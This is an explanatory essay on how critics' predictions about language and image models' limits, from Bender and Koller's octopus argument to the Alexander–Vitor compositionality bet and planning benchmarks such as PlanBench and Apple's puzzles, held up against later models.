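In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

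Bender and Koller accept that the octopus might pass for B in small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can only repeat something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and needs a weapon, the octopus cannot help. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reads these scenes as "illustrative, not diagnostic", meaning that they explain the argument and were never meant as a test. That is a fair reading of the story, but Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on text "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

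Bender and Koller made a more precise prediction, about arithmetic, in an appendix. They had first asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, how to fend off a bear, and it suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They did not say what a good answer would be, so a later model's advice would be hard to mark. Then they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of its five attempts gave a number (seven, six, ten and five). They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

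This claim clearly specified what was impossible and for which class of system, and it was already false when the critics presented their paper in July 2020. OpenAI had released its GPT-3 paper in May. GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text, so it was a pure language model by the critics' definition. After a few worked examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17.

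### Whether any output could refute the argument

The argument that text cannot carry meaning does not depend on arithmetic. Bender and Koller borrow the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. That person cannot learn what the words mean, because each definition leads only to more Chinese. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, Harnad holds that words alone cannot connect language to the world.

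The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the problem more exact in 1981 by showing that one can systematically swap what the words of a language refer to without changing which sentences are true. A learner who sees only sentences therefore can't tell which assignment of words to things is right, however many sentences it sees. One reply is that people can refer to things through other speakers. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other people can tell them apart. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words might refer in the same way.

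Even if Putnam's argument shows that text-only models lack meaning, it gives no basis for predicting that chatbots will fail, because his swap leaves every sentence unchanged. Their successes therefore cannot refute it. The same is true of Searle's Chinese Room.

Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus would fail also depended on the premise that, because people always have new things to say, a system without meaning would have to "memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". GPT-3's arithmetic counts against this premise. The model correctly answered most of the three-digit additions in its test although almost none of them appeared in its training data, so it must have learned something more general than a list of answers.

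Bender and Koller considered one result that might count against their conclusion about meaning. Some models learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If these became as accurate as models trained on translations, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. Large language models now translate well, but they don't meet the condition as written. Google researchers found more than 30 million translated pairs in the training data of one of them. Even if a model did meet the condition, Bender and Koller could keep their conclusion, because they had already written that accurate translation might not require understanding.

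They also exempted systems that learn from more than text, such as from photographs or from people's labels for how two passages relate. Most chatbots since late 2022 have learned partly from people's ratings of their answers, and many from images. Because the 2020 argument does not cover these chatbots, good advice about bears from one of them would not refute it, and the argument does not show that they lack meaning.

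In 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a language model, which they described as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning. "Haphazardly" is a claim about behaviour, and it is a poor description of a system that can prove new theorems. Aaronson's headline about parrots and the Riemann hypothesis is a fair reply to that claim, but we cannot tell from a proof whether its symbols mean anything to the system that wrote it.

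### Prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, listed GPT-2's mistakes in an essay in January 2020. That August, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) did the same for GPT-3.

| Prompt, shortened | Model | How it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Six frogs are on a log. Two leave, but three join. The number is now | GPT-2 | Seventeen |
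| I left my clothes at the dry cleaner's and haven't picked them up. Where are they? | GPT-2 | At my mom's house |
| You add a teaspoon of grape juice to your cranberry juice. You have a cold and can't smell it. You are thirsty, so you | GPT-3 | Drink it and die |
| The dining table is wider than the doorway. To get it into the living room, you will have to | GPT-3 | Saw the door in half |

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever about how those words relate to the world", but did not say what result would change their minds. They published their full list of prompts and warned that it was unsystematic and that nobody should use it to measure progress. They also conceded that rewording a prompt could help, since GPT-3 got the juice question right when the prompt first explained that some mixtures were dangerous and others safe.

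Because of that warning, Marcus and Davis would not have to revise anything if a later model succeeded on these prompts. But the concession about rewording weakens their conclusion, because if GPT-3 could answer a reworded question correctly, it had the relevant information and had failed to use it.

Downes, a writer on education technology, replied in 2020 that another tenfold increase in data would fix such mistakes. By March 2022, some of these mistakes had disappeared. According to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), GPT-3 had once rambled about corn and krill when asked about a spurious correlation with Donald Trump's tweets, but now gave the same sensible answer every time. The post raised the suspicion that OpenAI was patching embarrassing answers by hand.

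A more ordinary explanation was that OpenAI had changed its default model in January to one trained on answers that people had written and rated, which would improve replies to many questions at once. Downes had a different fix in mind. One can test for patching by asking new questions, as Caplan did to test for contamination.

In June the blogger Scott Alexander reran the published prompts and argued that each new model corrected most of the previous one's mistakes. Marcus replied that new mistakes would keep turning up. Aaronson (2022) wrote in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that Marcus, Davis, Hofstadter and the psychologist Steven Pinker were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

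Marcus was right that people would find new mistakes in models' answers, but people make mistakes too. To show that a model lacks an ability, a critic needs to show how often it fails on questions written before anyone has seen its answers. Today's chatbots can count the frogs and find the clothes, but this is weak evidence by itself because the prompts have been on the web for years and are probably in the training data.

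### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Douglas Hofstadter took a similar approach in a June 2022 article in *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3 questions with no sensible answer. It gave the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes, and it dated the Golden Gate Bridge's second journey across Egypt to October 2016. Hofstadter called it "cluelessly clueless", by which he meant that it was unaware of its own ignorance.

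*The Economist*'s readers soon tried other prompts. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* argued that GPT-3 could reject absurd questions if the prompt said it was allowed to. Slides by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, on the National Academies website, show the same result with Hofstadter's own questions. The prompt told GPT-3 to reply "Nonsense" to nonsense and included an ordinary question about the 1992 Olympics. GPT-3 then answered "Nonsense" to the questions about the Channel and the bridge.

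GPT-3 could therefore recognize that these questions were absurd, but it answered them as if they made sense unless someone told it not to. That was still a fault, since a person would not need the instruction. A fuller test would also include questions that sound absurd but have answers, such as who moved London Bridge to Arizona, because otherwise a model could pass by answering "Nonsense" to anything odd.

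Hofstadter had limited his conclusion to the systems of the day. He wrote that he was "at present very sceptical" that they had any consciousness, but acknowledged that networks with senses and bodies might one day recognise absurd questions.

In 2023 Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about what AI could do. In a video interview that *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* brought to wider attention, he said he had always thought machines could match human intelligence in principle, but that this was too far off to worry about. He now expected them to overtake people soon, and described the collapse of his core beliefs as traumatic. He was especially surprised that anything like deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, because his theory of the mind depends on loops.

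Hofstadter had not named in advance any result that would change his mind. He revised his belief because of the general pace of progress, and he openly said which part of his theory was in trouble. He did not extend this revision to consciousness. Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* reports that he was not persuaded when he later replied to a reader who believed a chatbot had shown signs of consciousness. This is consistent with his 2022 essay, which treated recognising nonsense and being conscious as separate matters.

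### LeCun's table and Chomsky's apple

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He argued that everyone knows this, but no text explains it.

LeCun's claim was much easier to test than the octopus story, because it was about a particular fact and applied to models of any size. It failed within about a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later cited it as an example of a sceptic's mistake, since GPT-4 could easily reason about such situations. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, but the text-only GPT-3.5 could answer the question too. A model can learn the general pattern from text about trays, carts and coffee that spills when someone bumps a table, even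 if people seldom write that an object moves with the table under it.

In 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, fifty times the roughly 2 × 10^13 bytes of text used to train a large model. This difference may explain why children learn some things that models don't, but it cannot show that any particular fact is missing from text, which was the testable part of his 2022 claim.

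The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull made a different objection in the *New York Times* in March 2023. They wrote that a machine can describe an apple falling and predict that the next one will fall, but that intelligence also requires explaining why and saying what could not happen. If a chatbot explains gravity correctly, they can reply that it is repeating someone else's explanation. They do not say in the essay what output would show that a machine had explained something itself.

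The essay also contained two claims that people could check. One concerned the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people can't talk to John. Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that a program "may well" misread it as saying that John won't talk to other people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. Readers gave the sentence to ChatGPT, which interpreted it correctly. This made the example look poor but didn't strictly refute the claim, which was only that a program may well make the mistake.

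The other claim was that such programs learn languages impossible for humans just as easily as human languages. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, some with scrambled word order and others with grammar rules that depended on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more easily. This is evidence against the claim as written, though only for small models and the languages Kallini's team chose. Chomsky had a stroke in June 2023, before these results appeared.

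### What Bender, LeCun and Marcus hold now

Bender still rejects the idea that language models understand. Her later lecture slides repeat the argument about form and meaning and label generative AI "Not 'AI'". In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". That label, like the octopus argument, concerns what the systems are. To apply it to current chatbots, Bender must explain why ratings and images do not supply what text lacked, since her 2020 paper allowed that such data might.

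LeCun has kept his general view but no longer gives the kind of example that failed. In May 2024 he told the *Financial Times* that language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", as PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head* reports, but he gave no testable definition. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he says that "just training on text" will never produce human-level intelligence. Few leading developers now train on text alone, so their success would not refute this claim.

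LeCun has since left Meta to found a company that builds world models, systems that predict the results of a given action. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika, he describes using such models to design chemical compounds, treat patients and control robots. These goals could test his own approach, but he does not say that a language model's success at them would change his mind.

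Marcus also continues to deny that language models reason as people do. According to the summary of his conversation with the physicist Brian Greene in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, developers are quietly abandoning the idea that scale is enough and finding ways to compensate. Marcus argued in 2025 that models which write and run code vindicate his view that neural networks need help from symbolic programs. He had called for such hybrids long before, so he did not invent this argument after the fact. But the argument does not explain why later models could answer his prompts about frogs and dry cleaning without running code. He has made similar arguments about image generators, and has also bet money on AI's limits.

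## What did a three-year bet on picture prompts settle?

In June 2022 Scott Alexander asked DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator, for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. The pictures had most of the right shapes and colours, but DALL-E 2 didn't put them together as the prompt described. Linguists call the missing ability compositionality, which means working out what a phrase means from its words and the way they combine. "A red sphere on a blue cube" and "a blue sphere on a red cube" contain the same words, so a system that uses only which words occur cannot tell them apart.

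In *My Bet*, Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems. A reader called Vitor thought this was naive. In a comment reprinted in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025), Vitor called DALL-E 2's confusion "the very heart of the issue". He argued that such scenes require an internal model of the world and added that "truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me", meaning as hard as building AI with a human's general intelligence. He offered to bet on it and asked for ideas on how to test the claim.

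### Five prompts and a hundred dollars

Alexander proposed that on 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator they could get access to, and that he would choose which one:

- Stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth
- Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
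- 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The generator would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Vitor would pay Alexander $100 if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail. Otherwise Alexander would pay Vitor. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern would settle any disagreement about the pictures.

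Most of the scenes contain a detail that real pictures seldom show. Foxes don't normally wear lipstick, so a generator that relies on what usually goes together will put the lipstick on the astronaut. DALL-E 2, which scored 0 out of 5, made this mistake and in one picture merged the fox and the astronaut into a single creature.

The terms specify a task, a system, a date and a judge, but not what Vitor would believe about world models if he lost. They also set a low bar, since three correct pictures out of fifty could be enough to win. Suppose a generator draws each scene correctly one time in fifteen, and each attempt is independent. It has about a 50% chance of getting a given prompt right at least once in ten tries, and so about a 50% chance of winning the bet.

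### A victory claimed too early

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had scored 3 out of 5. He had tried four generators and counted the best one. Imagen did not allow images of people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He gave passes to the cat, llama and basketball images, although the robot holding the basketball barely looked like a farmer. He excused this because the original bet had not asked for a robot.

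Alexander was therefore the first to depart from the terms. He had altered the prompts, marked the pictures himself and made an allowance after seeing them. Here the person who expected fast progress changed the terms, though sceptics are usually the ones accused of doing so. In 2025 he wrote that he and Vitor had agreed on the robots. A few days later, in *Open Thread 390*, Alexander accepted Vitor's complaint that he had shifted the terms and declared victory without consulting him, and he apologised.

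Readers objected to the 2022 announcement at once, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Surge AI concluded that only the cat had clearly passed. The raters split evenly on the llama, partly because some thought the bell was a globe.

Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or lipstick, and people took the key for a cane, an umbrella or a doughnut. This is a stricter check than asking whether a picture matches its prompt, because someone who has read the prompt knows what to look for. Raters who did not know which system had drawn which pictures preferred the older DALL-E 2 on two of the five prompts. Imagen's advantage was therefore smaller than Alexander's scores of 0 and 3 had suggested. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to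 wait.

### From two out of five to five out of five

Forecasters made the same mistake as Alexander. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, answering *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), gave a 90% chance that Chen would judge the bet won that year. Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (January 2024) that the better of two new generators had scored 2 out of 5. It drew the cat correctly nine times in ten but never put the bell near the llama's tail.

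*Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* claimed in late 2024 that Imagen 3, a later version of Google's Imagen, scored 4 out of 5. Alexander gave it 3, based on pictures it had produced that December. He could not reach Chen to confirm the score, so he let the bet continue.

| Prompt | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
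|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cat in top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama with bell | No | Raters tied | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fox in lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Farmer with red basketball | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (unofficial) | 5 |

On 1 June 2025, the date set in the bet's terms, a reader ran the prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o, which drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to count the orange-looking basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

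This result was much stronger than the bet required. A generator that drew each scene correctly half the time would get all five right at the first attempt only about 3% of the time. Alexander came to think the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some pictures right by luck.

Vitor conceded, saying he had been too pessimistic, though not by much, since he would have won a two-year bet. He also said that the prompts had been a bit too easy and that compositionality was still one of the main weaknesses of current AI. His example was asking a chatbot to add a small feature to a program and getting back about half the program.

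GPT-4o drew these five scenes without a human's general intelligence, so drawing them doesn't require it. Hofstadter had to give up a similar belief about chess after Deep Blue. Vitor can still say, as he did in 2022, that nobody has "truly" solved the problem, but he decided the prompts were too easy only after losing.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus (2025) replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that success on a few prompts showed general mastery of compositionality. Alexander had invited this objection by saying in the first sentence of his post that the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality".

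Marcus gave two reasons for discounting the win. One was that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on pictures made to match them. The other was that he could easily find new failures. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel.

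Marcus had made the main objection well before the bet ended. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (June 2022), he wrote that the real question about language models was whether the general kinds of failure would persist, not "the replicability of the specific strings" he and Ernest Davis had tested. He also said developers might have added known examples to the training data.

That September, Marcus (2022) applied the same reasoning to Alexander's prompts in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* He objected that five items were too few, that no school exam allows ten tries at each question, and that Alexander had tried several models and announced the best result. He preferred Winoground, a benchmark in which a system must match two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as plants surrounding a lightbulb and a lightbulb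 surrounding plants. People got about 90% right, while none of the models tested by the benchmark's makers did much better than chance. In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander granted that Marcus had a point about drawing conclusions from five examples, but still thought the pictures were some evidence of progress.

Marcus therefore kept his belief for a reason he had given beforehand, and he had never accepted Vitor's test as his own. But he did not say in 2022 how rare the failures would have to become before he changed his mind. He wrote that if language models ever stopped being weak at understanding the world, "I can retire", but he did not explain how anyone would recognise that change.

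New scenes of similar difficulty can test for contamination, much as Caplan's new exam did. Alexander replied that GPT-4o did well on such scenes, and Marcus himself had reported that it correctly drew a nightclub where a scientist holds up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. Contamination is therefore a poor explanation for the win.

Marcus's stage prompt is harder to explain away. It combines five characters, several with the wrong number of parts, and GPT-4o made mistakes when it had to get them all right at once. Alexander had found much the same limit when he asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper announcing his victory, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. GPT-4o did not get that image quite right.

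Davis could measure how often ChatGPT failed because he had kept a fixed set of 17 odd requests, such as a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), he gave ChatGPT three tries at each and told it what was wrong after each failure. It failed on 11 requests in November 2024 and four in July 2025.

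Some of that improvement could come from contamination, since Davis had already published the requests. He added only one new request, for a bicycle with both pedals visible, and GPT-4o failed it. GPT-4o also failed to draw a bicycle with no wheels. It first left the front wheel on, and after Davis pointed this out, it still drew the chain wrong.

### Alexander's case from past failures

Alexander argued more broadly that critics had repeatedly named something AI could not do without real understanding, and that a later model had then done it by what they called pattern matching. He concluded that understanding is pattern matching at a greater depth, so people and machines differ only in degree.

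The record of past failures is good evidence that the next model will fix many of the current one's mistakes. It is weaker evidence about understanding, for a reason Alexander himself gave in 2022. He imagined a version of the chatbot ELIZA that no longer greeted a user who typed "Hello" in the middle of a conversation. The change would fix a fault that critics had pointed out, but the program would still have nothing like human intelligence.

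In June 2022, Marcus had also offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed. Marcus and Alexander both expected GPT-4 to make these mistakes but disagreed about what the mistakes would mean, so the bet could not have settled their argument.

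Alexander offered a forecast that could go against him. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, and suggested comparing it with a ten-year-old. His forecast addresses how common failures are, which Marcus's proposed bet left out.

### Marcus's prediction for 2027

In his 2025 reply, Marcus predicted that people would still easily find failures of compositionality at the end of 2027. He attributed this to "limitations inherent in LLMs". He had found half a dozen failures in less than an hour, all of which even a teenager would notice. Those figures could make a usable test, but he did not make them terms of his prediction or name a judge.

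Image generators have since succeeded at one of Marcus's best-known examples of their failures, a horse riding an astronaut. In 2022, his *Horse rides astronaut* discussed Imagen's failure to draw the scene. A Google scientist got the right picture by rewording the request, which suggested to Marcus that Imagen could draw the scene but had failed to connect the words to it. In June 2025, his *Image generation* reported that Imagen 4 still failed four times out of four. In April 2026, Willison posted a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle.

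Nobody appears to have published a test of a 2026 model on the stage prompt, which asks for a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a bicycle without wheels. The nearest evidence is Keleher's *Nano Banana 2 Partially Passes the Seven-legged Spider Test*, which found that Google's 2026 model no longer added extra legs, as models often had a year earlier, but cut one leg short and still did not draw the spider properly. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 correctly drew a covered walkway that other models usually missed, but added a building that doesn't exist.

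These results suggest that generators now handle who is riding whom better than how many legs something has. But the results come from a few pictures that people chose to post, so they don't show how often the models fail. Marcus's prediction has a year left. If failures do become hard to find, people may still disagree about what that means for LLMs. Alexander expected the remaining errors to disappear once a system could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue. Marcus did not say whether he would count such a system as an LLM.

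## Can language models plan, and what did the critics accept as proof?

In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. Critics of language models have often tested them on it because the rules are exact and researchers can generate as many new problems as they need. A computer can also check every step of a plan, whereas people can disagree about whether a picture matches its prompt.

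### A small planning problem

The usual example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The hand has four actions, each with preconditions:

- Pick up a block from the table, if nothing is on it and the hand is empty.
- Put the block it is holding on the table.
- Unstack a block from another, if nothing is on it and the hand is empty.
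- Stack the block it is holding on another block, if nothing is on that one.

One plan is to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. Someone who put A on B as soon as A was free would have to undo the move, because the hand can't pick up B while A is on top of it. The two parts of the goal interact, so a planner has to find the right order.

A program checks the plan, so no person has to judge the result. It goes through the actions in order, keeping track of where each block is, and rejects the plan at the first action whose preconditions don't hold. If all the preconditions hold, it checks whether the final state meets the goal.

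### Kambhampati's renaming test

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argued in *Communications of the ACM* in September 2023 that language models do not plan. In his view they do "universal approximate retrieval", producing something close to what was in their training data. The result can look like a plan and sometimes works. GPT-4 had solved about 30% of his group's Blocksworld problems, and he wanted to know whether it had worked out those plans or retrieved them.

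His group therefore renamed the actions and objects but kept the rules the same. In the version called Mystery Blocksworld, the hand "attacks" a block instead of picking it up, and a block "craves" the one beneath it. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planner, which treats names as arbitrary symbols, but GPT-4's score collapsed.

People would probably find the renamed version harder too, so a lower score does not prove that a system can't plan. A high score is stronger evidence, because few solved problems on the web use the renamed terms, such as one object "craving" another.

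Kambhampati did not say what score would change his mind, but he did say beforehand how he would explain some successes. If a person kept prompting the model until its plan was right, the credit would belong to the person. If someone trained a model further on planning problems and it improved, the training would only have turned planning into retrieval. His point about prompting is sound, but the one about training is too broad. Developers improve models at everything by training them, so a critic could use it to explain away any success. The renaming test can limit when that explanation applies, since retrieved plans should be of little use on new problems with unfamiliar names.

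In *Position: LLMs Can't Plan* (February 2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that LLMs "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They proposed having an LLM suggest plans and a separate program, a verifier, check them and report errors back. That July, Kambhampati still called LLMs "n-gram models on steroids" in the abstract of his ICML talk, *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?* An n-gram model is an old method that predicts each word from the few before it.

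### From GPT-4 to o1

Kambhampati's group built the PlanBench benchmark in 2022. Its standard set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, by Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, reported that GPT-4 solved 35% of these problems without a worked example, but only one of the 600 after the terms in them were renamed. Llama 3.1, the best of the older models, solved 63%, but only five problems after renaming.

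They also told GPT-4 what each new name meant, and it still solved only 10% of the problems. This is good evidence for Kambhampati's view of GPT-4. A model that could plan in ordinary Blocksworld would only have needed to translate the problem first, and LLMs are good at translating.

OpenAI had just released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which solved 98% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 53% of the renamed ones in Mystery Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld might have been in its training data by then, so the group made another version in which every name was a random string. o1-preview solved 37% of those problems, while earlier models had scored zero. If o1-preview had only been retrieving plans, it should have scored close to zero too.

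OpenAI's o1-preview was still unreliable, solving 24% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the goal was impossible, it said so 27% of the time and wrote a full plan 54% of the time. It cost $42 per hundred problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every problem in the standard set on a personal computer, taking about a quarter of a second each.

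### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models had a more general weakness. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
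- In checker jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a line, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In river crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- The last puzzle is Blocksworld.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move. They did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost nothing beyond a certain size. Their reasoning also became shorter near that size, although they had room to write more. They began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, which takes 255 moves, and river crossing at three pairs, which takes 11. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

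Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called the argument "undeniably powerful". He thought it made the same point he had made since 1998, that neural networks generalise well to cases like their training data and badly to others. He admitted that many people also fail with eight discs, but said general AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. He did not say that an LLM solving the puzzle would change his mind about LLMs. Kambhampati, whom he quoted, was milder and called the failure to learn an algorithm reliably "not a complete deal killer".

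### What the replies to Apple got right

The most damaging reply concerned the river-crossing puzzles. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that some of them had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the rule that, with *k* seats in the boat, *n* pairs can cross only if *k* is at least 4 or *n* is at most 2*k* − 1. A boat with three seats can therefore take five pairs across but not six. Apple had set puzzles with six or more pairs and three seats, and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

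Shojaee and colleagues later removed those puzzles. They explained that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, which is a vague description of a puzzle that cannot be solved. But the models had already failed with three pairs, so the removal does not change their main result on river crossing.

Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room to write. A move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and Apple allowed 64,000, enough for 12 or perhaps 13 discs. Fifteen discs would need about 330,000 tokens, so failing at that size is not evidence about the models' reasoning, and Apple dropped the towers with more than 12 discs.

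But eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens for the list of moves, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first wrong move with eight discs usually came around move 40 or 50. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with 30,000 tokens and found that no answer was cut short.

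Occasional slips don't fully explain the collapse either. Marcus gives Claude's accuracy as just under 80% with seven discs. Eight discs take about twice as many moves, so at the same rate of slips per move its accuracy should have been about 0.8², or 64%, but it was close to zero. Lawsen argues that models stop listing moves when a solution looks too long, and quotes one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That could explain the failures on larger towers, but not a wrong move 40 moves into a list.

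Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, and nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because, as Marcus noted, such programs are all over the web. Apple's result is best read as a finding about carrying out a long procedure by hand.

Shojaee and colleagues defended the ban on programs with a reasonable comparison to a maths exam that requires students to integrate by hand. They also cited Searle's Chinese Room to argue that a system can use tools without understanding, but that argument applies equally to a system that writes out every move.

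### New problems with scrambled names

The best evidence on newer models is in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, by the planning researchers Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), who have since added models from 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, an elevator that collects passengers, and a kitchen that makes sandwiches for children with allergies. They generated 45 new problems in each, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's standard problems.

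Each model had one attempt at each problem and no tools. It received the formal rules, a list of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains. A standard program, VAL, checked whether each plan worked. For comparison, the researchers gave three conventional planners 30 minutes per problem. Two of these planners had won sections of the 2023 competition. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the models again.

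| System | Solved with ordinary names, of 360 | Solved with scrambled names, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, is small and depends on the choice of domains. It solved 44 of the sandwich problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without that domain, Scorpion Maidu would lead 211 to 201. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much weaker at coordinating planetary rovers, where it solved 16 problems to LAMA's 34. But a model can show that it can plan without beating the best planners. The scrambled column matters more for Kambhampati's claim, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only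 14 fewer problems there.

A model might still recognise a familiar domain under the scrambled names and recall how to solve it. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning. It regularly identified four domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never the other four. Its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognition therefore doesn't explain the result, unless the model recognised domains without writing that it had.

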